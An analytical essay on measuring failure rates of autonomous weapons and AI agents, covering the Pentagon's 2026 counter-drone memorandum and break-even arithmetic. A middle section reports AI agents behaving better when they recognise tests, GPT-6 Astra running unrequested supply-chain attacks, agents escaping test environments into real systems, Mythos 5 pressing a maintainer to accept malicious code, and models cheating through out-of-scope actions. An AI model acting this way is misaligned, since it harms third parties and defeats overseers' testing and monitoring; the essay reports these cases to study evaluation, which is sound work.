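Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. He ordered faster approvals for counter-drone weapons the same month, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo also called for talks with Congress by the end of 2026 on "service-like" authorities. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has. The armed services run their own operational tests, so "service-like" authorities could well include testing.

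Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would create a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision was only in the Senate text, and Congress may leave it out of the final act.

The command's own test authority would shorten the time between a problem appearing in the field and a tested fix. Ukraine's experience with jamming shows how damaging a three-month delay can be. The planners also want to give results more weight than paperwork. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys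 in quantity.

The risk is that the same organisation would choose weapons, press for their rapid fielding and judge whether they work. The National Research Council raised a similar concern about the scoring conferences of the 1990s. The armed services already have a conflict of interest because they test weapons they want to buy, but DOT&E exists to provide an independent check. Keeping that check would depend on the office retaining its power to approve the command's test plans and having enough staff to use it.

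Competitions also exaggerate the winner's performance. Suppose ten drones each have a true hit rate of 60%, and each takes 20 shots in a competition. By chance alone, the drone with the most hits will on average score about 76%. If the Pentagon buys that drone expecting 76%, the drone will fall short in service even without an enemy. Retesting only the winner would correct the estimate cheaply.

A competition provides hardly any evidence about unintended engagements unless the organisers put friendly troops, civilian vehicles or good substitutes for them on the range and count every mistaken attack. Even then, 20 shots per drone would be far too few to measure the rate.

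## AI agents whose behaviour in tests may differ from their behaviour in use

An artillery shell flies the same way whether its target stands on a test range or on a battlefield. An agent built on a large language model may not be so consistent. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one piece at a time, and an agent is such a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it uses to work through a task in many steps. Companies use agents to write software and search the web, and security testers use them to attack computer networks. (Directive 3000.09 does not cover military agents of that last kind.)

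An AI agent may detect signs that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, its failure rate in the test will differ from its failure rate in use, even if the tasks, tools and networks are identical. All the estimates so far require trials that are a fair sample of later use, and matching the conditions doesn't guarantee that for an agent.

### When a system can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can presumably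 also work out that it is being tested.

Developers accept that this weakens their own results. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show. (Alignment here means that a model acts as its developers and users intend.)

The effect on a measured rate can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 60% of its tests and always behaves well in them, and that it fails in 5% of the tests it does not recognise. The testers will measure

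0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 5% = 2%

Suppose a model fails 5% of the tasks it believes are real, never fails a task it recognises as a test, and never mistakes a real task for a test. Its failure rate in use is 5%, but if it recognises 60% of its tests, its measured rate is 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of its tests but is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate drops to 0.25%. The developer might report an eightfold improvement while the rate in use is still 5%.

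Test recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If a model passes 300 tests but recognises 270 of them as tests, only the other 30 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10% per task instead of 1%. Testers would also have to know which 30. They can read the chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it acts, and count the runs in which it mentions a test. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI wants auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

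Test awareness can also raise the measured failure rate. A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation might attack a target it would otherwise leave alone, since nobody would get hurt.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Even if a model never recognises a test, scale remains a problem. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts (the requests people give a model), while models in use answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tried to estimate rare behaviours in use from small tests. It used extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records.

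The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Each prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is still a warning. The steps are:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test set.
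2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the fit supplies C and k. For an invented example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Extending the curve gives:

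| One prompt in | Exceeds an elicitation probability of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

On this curve, the model fails about 1.3 times per million prompts. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. If it shows none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3,000 failures per million prompts. The elicitation probabilities contain information that is lost when testers only count passes and failures.

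Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets that stood in for deployment. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

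| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability (from 1,000 prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. A minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of it, because 72% of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

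Jones and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered deployments 1,000 times bigger than the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating three orders of magnitude further. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. Evaluation awareness breaks the same assumption, because a model that recognises test prompts has a different probability of producing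 the behaviour in response to them. The forecast is then based on how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

The cost of testing agents is another obstacle. When the unwanted behaviour is a particular sentence, testers can read its probability directly from the model. For broader behaviours, they must sample many answers to each prompt, and a single agent run can take hours. In an AISI test published on 1 December, an agent's median attempt to break into a simulated company network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Running 1,000 such tasks 100 times each would cost about $17 million and take 176 years of running time, though many runs could happen in parallel.

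### Sampling from an altered model

Extreme-value forecasts deal with variation between prompts, but a model can also fail on a single, harmless prompt because of an unlucky sequence of its own random choices. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of such failures by importance sampling. In a traffic simulation, this method makes hard braking common and then corrects the count. Here, it uses an altered copy of the model in place of the altered traffic.

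They adjust the copy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it produces the rare event often. The training rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for straying far from the original. They then draw N fresh outputs from the copy and calculate

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Φ(y) × p(y)/q(y)

where Φ(y) is 1 if output y contains the event and 0 if not, p(y) is the probability that the original model would produce y, and q(y) is the probability that the copy would. Each probability is a product over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the output. Suppose that the event needs two unlikely choices, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 in the original and 0.5 and 0.2 in the copy. The original produces the event once in ten million outputs and the copy once in ten, so each occurrence counts as one millionth.

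Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were a given word or set of words appearing in a short text, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, using 128 outputs per estimate.

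Training the copy takes more computing time than it saves when the event is fairly common. The next table shows this for events in which GPT-2 had to produce three given words in order within ten tokens. It gives the number of outputs needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, and the overall saving in computing time after counting training.

| True probability | Outputs from the original | Outputs from the altered copy | Overall saving |
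|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | None (2.4 times the cost) |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

Like the traffic simulation that missed the pedestrian behind the van, the method can omit a route to the event if the copy learns one route and neglects another, and the collected outputs won't reveal the omission. Longer tasks also make the importance weights harder to control. If the ratio of p to q is 0.1% above 1 at each token, the weight reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens, and an agent can produce far more tokens than that in a task. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens.

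They also kept the prompt fixed. If that prompt looks like a test, their method efficiently estimates how often the model fails when it appears to be tested, which may differ from how often it fails in use. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varies the users instead. It adapts subset simulation to estimate how often a population of users gets a model to break its rules, but the tester has to supply the share of users who are hostile.

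### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

AISI measured a more serious behaviour directly, at rates high enough that it needed no rare-event method. In September 2026 it reported how often OpenAI's models attacked targets without permission during a simulated security test. It counted supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker compromises software that the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters (classifiers) designed to block such activity.

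The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol, but also with other sample sizes. With 48 runs, the exact 95% intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and the upper bound for GPT-5.5 would be about 6%. The gap between Astra and Sol would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but the result of "none" for GPT-5.5 would not be enough to show that it attacks less often than Sol.

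Sol may have completed fewer supply-chain attacks than Astra partly because it is a weaker attacker, since a count of completed attacks leaves out failed attempts. In AISI's December test, Astra broke into the simulated company network in every completed run and Sol in none. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

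OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because the operational profiles differ. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and Sol in 0.2%, and that in situations like AISI's they misbehave at 29.2% and 6.3%. Astra is then safer overall if fewer than about one task in 230 presents such a situation. Above that share Sol is safer, but neither set of tests measures how often such situations arise in use.

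### Is 29.2% too high or too low for use?

As an estimate of the failure rate per ordinary task, 29.2% is far too high. Few tasks involve attacking anything, the classifiers are normally on, and AISI used information from earlier incidents to look for this behaviour. A rough estimate for use would multiply three factors:

failure rate per task = share of tasks with such an opportunity × attack rate given the opportunity × share of attacks that the safeguards miss

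The failure rate is the share of tasks that give the agent an opportunity to attack, multiplied by the share of those opportunities it takes and the share of attacks the safeguards miss. AISI measured only the second, at 29.2%. If one task in 100,000 offers the opportunity and the safeguards miss one attack in 100, the failure rate is about three in 100 million tasks, or one missed attack every three or four days at ten million tasks a day. If one task in 1,000 offers the opportunity, there would be 29 missed attacks a day. The safeguards may also miss more attacks over time, since AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

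It is harder to say whether 29.2% overestimates or underestimates the second factor alone. Some features of the test probably raised the figure. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person could have refused permission, but many users leave agents to work alone. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

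AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. The true rate is higher than 29.2% if signs of a simulation made Astra more careful, and lower if they made it less careful. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. The test also covered a known kind of failure, and AISI calls spotting new kinds "an urgent and open technical question". Kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for add to the overall failure rate in use but not to any measured rate.

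### Tests that reached real systems

During the summer of 2026, several agents under test acted against real targets. In July, agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the open internet. Help Net Security lists both cases alongside an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

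AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, which it documented in more detail. Seven models made 122 attempts at two simulated networks. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

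Agents went out of bounds in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed widely among the seven models. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about half of its runs, Sol in one and the other five models in none. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

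The figure for a single model also depends on what testers count. AISI had reported earlier in July that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber tests by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted this at a rate of 12.6%, twice its later rate of completed supply-chain attacks.

These incidents are better evidence than a simulation in that the targets were real, but the tests made such behaviour more likely. The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. According to OpenAI, though, AISI had not told them explicitly how they could use that access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that misconfigurations also led some agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no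 solution within its scope. Clearer instructions and a correctly configured task would probably have lowered the rate of such behaviour, though users also give vague instructions and impossible tasks.

AISI could not establish when Mythos 5 recognised that its actions were real, and called the evidence "a mixed picture", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. If the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its belief that it was in a test made a real attack more likely. This would be the opposite of the error testers usually worry about, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use.

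Large test campaigns therefore risk affecting systems outside the test, which a missile range mostly prevents. At AISI's July rate, about 25 of the 300 runs needed for a 1% bound would include unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Testers can cut off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic and gives the agent another sign that it is being tested.

Monitoring agents in actual use avoids that trade-off, and OpenAI says it is deploying such monitoring broadly. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate depends on the share of failures the monitor catches. A million tasks without an alert imply a rate of at most about four per million if the monitor catches 80% of failures, and 30 per million if it catches 10%. Measuring that share requires staging failures for the monitor to find. AISI's red team already stress-tests the internal monitors of AI companies, but an agent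 may also recognise a staged failure as a test.

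## The 2026 US counter-drone memorandum and how to weigh a failure rate against an enemy threat

A commander cannot decide whether to field a weapon from its failure rate alone, because a base without the weapon may lose people and equipment to the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted this reasoning as Pentagon policy for counter-drone equipment, including jammers and lasers, in a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026. The policy responds to a surge of unauthorised drones over American military bases.

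### What Hegseth ordered

The five-page memorandum targets the approvals that have slowed counter-drone equipment, such as weapons safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Hegseth set up in August 2025 to lead the work against small drones, coordinates the effort.

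ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals and finish the paperwork later. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If officials do not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Officials must also use clearances that another service or agency has given for the same equipment.

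The department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, adds that the rules on when crews may use the equipment stay the same. The memorandum therefore speeds up approvals without giving software more freedom to fire. Most counter-drone weapons that pick their own targets would not need the Pentagon's senior reviews anyway, because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that defend bases.

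Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that most of the changes concern lawyers. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems. The new copy also drops a line that had the deputy help coordinate "a fielding review". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. Officials must still record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

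This record-keeping gives reviewers who want to avoid trouble a reason to approve requests. An official who refuses one has to justify the refusal in writing, and the refusal goes to the task force as a risk. The published accounts mention no matching report for approvals. The pressure to approve may be useful if reviewers have been too cautious, but a log of refusals cannot show whether they have been. "Low or manageable risk" also has no numerical definition, much like "sufficient confidence" in Directive 3000.09.

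### Earlier versions of the argument

Hegseth had been making the case for more than a year. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). The U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations* reports that Brigadier General Matt Ross, the task force's director, said many people talk about the risk of action but he wanted to think about "the risk of inaction".

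The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued the broadest version in its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

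The strategy makes a good case for pushing updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and Excalibur's collapse under Russian jamming shows what happens without them. But Hegseth settled the comparison of risks in advance for every AI system, although a failure in a model that helps to select targets has very different consequences from a failure in one that drafts supply reports. The unclassified text requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not of failure rates. As worded, the board's power could also extend to the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, since a directive is not a statute. There is no public sign that the board has used it that way, and the law on operational testing would still apply.

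The Joint Staff took up the theme in its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. It approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News revealed the contents in June, in an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor it. It adds that the speed of war and enemy progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

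### A break-even failure rate

None of these documents contains the arithmetic needed to compare the two risks. The break-even failure rate is the rate at which the damage a system is expected to cause equals the enemy damage it prevents. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that an automatic firing mode at an air base would prevent two drone hits a year, worth $40 million in all, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake would cost $1 billion. The automatic mode breaks even if it causes

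$40 million / $1 billion = 0.04 mistaken shootdowns a year

or one every 25 years. If 20,000 friendly flights pass the base each year, the break-even rate per pass is

0.04 / 20,000 = 0.000002

or 2 in a million. Now suppose that the testers have flown 3,000 friendly passes without a mistake. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 per pass. That bound is 500 times too weak, since it would allow 20 mistaken shootdowns a year. Demonstrating 2 in a million takes 1.5 million clean passes.

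Reducing the exposure is much easier than collecting that evidence. If the crew turns on the automatic mode only during attacks, and 200 friendly flights pass in those hours, the break-even rate rises to 0.04/200, or 2 in 10,000 per pass, and 15,000 clean passes are enough.

| Use of the automatic mode | Damage prevented per year | Friendly passes at risk per year | Break-even rate per million passes | Clean passes needed |
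|---|---|---|---|---|
| All year at the air base | $40 million | 20,000 | 2 | 1.5 million |
| All year, ten times the attacks | $400 million | 20,000 | 20 | 150,000 |
| All year at a remote barracks | $40 million | 500 | 80 | 37,500 |
| At the air base during attacks only | $40 million | 200 | 200 | 15,000 |

The same weapon could therefore be acceptable at one site and reckless at another. Commanders can also increase the risk to friendly aircraft by using a weapon further out, where more of those aircraft will be within its reach. A December 2025 policy lets commanders defend bases beyond the fence line, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*.

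Engineers could collect the 15,000 passes without firing the weapon, by running the software with the launcher disconnected and recording every aircraft it would have attacked. The air base in the example would supply that many passes in nine months, but only about 1,640 in the memorandum's 30 days, enough for a bound of roughly 1 in 550. A hundred such bases running the same software would collect 1.5 million passes in nine months. Hegseth made the task force a repository for technical data and hazard assessments, so it could pool the results.

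The data would have two weaknesses. The software would have to stay unchanged for nine months while enemy drones kept changing, and nearly all the passes would take place in peacetime. During an attack, a friendly jet may come back low on fuel, on an unplanned route and with a dead transponder, so ordinary traffic provides little evidence about the 200 passes that matter most. Testers would have to stage some of those passes.

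The memorandum's interim approvals could fit this arithmetic well if officials attached the right conditions. In the example, limiting an approval to hours of actual attack would cut the exposure a hundredfold. The evidence for an unrestricted approval would be 500 times too weak.

The dollar values are also open to dispute. A government may consider killing its own passengers far worse than losing equipment of the same value to an enemy. An official who puts the cost of a mistaken shootdown at $5 billion instead of $1 billion needs five times as many clean passes.

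### When the estimate may be wrong

Nobody will collect 1.5 million passes for each software version, so a developer will probably offer an analysis instead. Suppose a simulation puts the failure rate at one in 100 million per pass, 200 times lower than the break-even rate. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) explains why such a small number should reassure officials less than it seems to. The number holds only if the analysis is sound, and the chance of a mistake in the analysis can be far greater than the estimated failure rate.

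Let X be a mistaken shootdown on a given pass and A the event that the analysis is sound. The vertical bar means "given that". Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

The developer has estimated only P(X | A). Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the failure rate would then be 1 in 10,000 per pass. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000001

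or one in a million, a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. At a 2% chance of a flaw, the system is at break-even, and above that it does more harm than good. Improving the simulated rate from one in 100 million to one in a billion would change almost nothing.

Ord and his colleagues distinguish between flaws in a theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would not react, but it did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

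The formula needs a guess for P(not A), so a developer could fairly object that anyone can invent a 1% chance of error to block any system. But operational tests reveal new failure modes so routinely that a figure well above 1% would be easy to defend for software that has not been through one. Under the formula, developers can also lower the risk without a better simulation by limiting what happens if the analysis is wrong, for example by using the automatic mode only during attacks or loading fewer interceptors.

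The same reasoning applies to the threat estimate, but the effect is much smaller. If there is a 10% chance that the true figure is ten drone hits a year rather than the estimated two, the expected number rises to 2.8. If there is a 10% chance that it is zero, the expected number falls to 1.8. The break-even rate changes by less than half in both cases. Doubt has a larger proportional effect when the estimate is close to zero, which is why a 1% doubt about the simulation multiplied the failure rate by a hundred.

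### How well anyone knows the threat

People who favour speed tend to assume that the threat is better understood than the weapon's failure rate, and during a war that is often true. Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an Arabic translation of one of his articles, reports that Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region over 39 days from 28 February 2026, and that at least eight American aircraft were destroyed or damaged. The drones averaged about 113 a day, and a count of 4,400 has a statistical margin of only about 3% (somewhat more in practice, because drones come in waves). The Patriot failure rate estimated from two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 is far less certain.

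Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million. Scharre says the real loss was greater, because only 15 remain and a replacement is far off. An automatic defence that prevented one such loss a year would break even at 0.3 mistaken shootdowns a year instead of 0.04.

Prewar estimates of enemy threats have often been badly wrong, because an enemy's weapons are difficult to count and its leaders' intentions are even harder to infer. In the late 1950s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians campaigned on the "missile gap". By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the estimate was 10 to 25 launchers. Israeli intelligence underestimated the threat in 1973, when it considered an Egyptian and Syrian attack unlikely until hours before it began.

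The yearly average in the example depends on such a forecast. Two hits a year could mean 20 hits in a war year and one war year in ten. If war comes only one year in 50, the average falls to 0.4 hits and the break-even rate to 0.008 shootdowns a year. If it comes one year in three, the break-even rate is about 0.13. Those guesses differ by a factor of 17, and counting drones in peacetime cannot show which is right. Restricting the automatic mode to attacks avoids much of this problem, since a commander can switch it on when a war starts without having predicted the war. But it gives no protection against the opening strike, which may be the most damaging.

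The threat is even less clear at home. The drones seen over American bases have raised fears of foreign surveillance, but a drone that only watches causes no damage that is easy to count towards the $40 million. In November 2026, six weeks after Hegseth signed the memorandum, Ross warned that it was easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*). He advised anyone buying counter-drone equipment to start by asking what the threat is. His task force, which collects reports of the "risk of inaction", was still trying to find out how large that risk was and had asked the intelligence agencies for authoritative assessments at home and abroad.

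General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in September that "we have to assume" that autonomous systems will hunt American formations, according to Military Times' *US military must adapt as formations will be 'hunted' by autonomous systems* (2026). That assumption is sensible for planning, but it can't be used in a break-even calculation because it isn't a rate.

The enemy also reacts to the defence. In the example, 200 friendly passes a year correspond to about 88 hours of attack. An enemy that learned how the automatic mode worked could send a few cheap drones each evening, when traffic is heavy, to keep it switched on. If it stayed on for four hours a day, about 3,300 friendly flights a year would pass while it was on, even at the average traffic rate. The break-even rate would fall to 12 in a million, and the evidence needed would rise from 15,000 clean passes to 250,000.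 Opponents also learn from one another, so a trick that works against one battery may soon appear on another front. Military Times reports that Russia, which received Iranian attack drones in 2022, has been sending Iran upgraded munitions, satellite imagery and targeting data for use against American forces.

### Steady losses and sudden ones

In the example, each quarter without the automatic mode costs the base $10 million in visible drone damage. At the break-even rate, a mistaken shootdown happens on average once in 25 years, so an officer on a three-year posting has about an 11% chance of witnessing one. Most commanders will therefore experience only the damage caused by waiting, which will tend to make them favour speed even when the two risks are equal.

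The value of a delay depends on what testers can learn during it. Suppose the automatic mode has a fault that makes it attack one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If the mode stays on, the fault has an 86% chance of causing a shootdown in the first year. A three-month trial with the launcher disconnected would include 5,000 passes and have a 39% chance of exposing the fault. If commanders would switch the mode off after one shootdown, the trial saves, on average, $340 million multiplied by the probability that the fault exists. Three months of drone damage cost $10 million, so the trial is worth running if that probability is above about 3%. For a simple jammer that other services have used for years, officials may reasonably estimate a lower probability and approve it at once. For new target-recognition software, 3% would be a very optimistic estimate.

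These sums treat every shootdown as a separate accident. Scharre's earlier report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), explains why that assumption fails for identical machines. A soldier's misjudgment is usually isolated, and the next soldier may judge the situation differently, but copies of the same software in the same situation will make the same mistake and can repeat it until people notice and intervene. The damage an autonomous weapon can do therefore depends heavily on how long people take to regain control.

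Suppose 100 bases each run at the break-even rate and together average four mistaken shootdowns a year. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more will happen in about one year out of 120. A shared software fault could produce the same average by making all 100 bases shoot down an aircraft on the same day, once in 25 years. The two cases are equal in the break-even calculation, but losing 100 aircraft in a day could ground an air force or break an alliance, so it would probably do far more harm than 100 separate losses. If the harm per aircraft were ten times greater, the acceptable rate would be ten times lower.

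The memorandum's rule on reusing clearances increases this danger, because one approval can put the same software on many bases. The rule also stops each service from repeating the same safety review, though a repeat would rarely find anything new. According to the press release, a review can be repeated only when "a material change creates a new risk", so someone has to recognise the change first. As with drone updates in Ukraine, releasing each version to a few bases first would limit the damage.

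People can also fail together, because crews share training, rules and sometimes a false radar picture, as the Patriot units that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 did. But people in different places seldom make the same mistake within the same minute.

### How often people get it wrong

Human crews also shoot down aircraft by mistake, though the example has so far assumed that the crews an automatic mode replaces never shoot down a friendly one. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while sailors reported it descending towards them. In 1994 two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired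 missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard.

Less serious mistakes also happen under less pressure. In February 2026, US border agents used a military laser at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, to shoot down what they thought were drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport.

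None of these cases gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the aircraft and balloons that crews correctly left alone. That number must be very large, since air-defence crews watch friendly aircraft every day. But two of the three airliner and helicopter disasters came during or just after real fighting, so a crew's failure rate under attack is probably much higher than its average. An automatic mode used only during attacks should therefore be compared with crews under attack.

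A poor human record lowers the standard that software has to meet. If crews cause h mistaken shootdowns a year, the software breaks even at

h + 0.04 shootdowns a year

If crews under attack shoot down one friendly aircraft in 2,000 passes, h is 0.1 at 200 passes a year. The software would be allowed up to 0.14 shootdowns a year, or 7 in 10,000 passes. About 4,300 clean passes would be enough, instead of 15,000.

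That argument needs a measured h, and crews are as hard to test as software. If testers put crews through 10,000 simulated passes under attack and saw five mistakes, the true rate could be as low as about 1.6 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That is the cautious figure to use when justifying the software, and it gives an h of about 0.03 a year and a requirement of about 8,300 clean passes. But crews in a simulator are not afraid, so they may make fewer mistakes than in battle.

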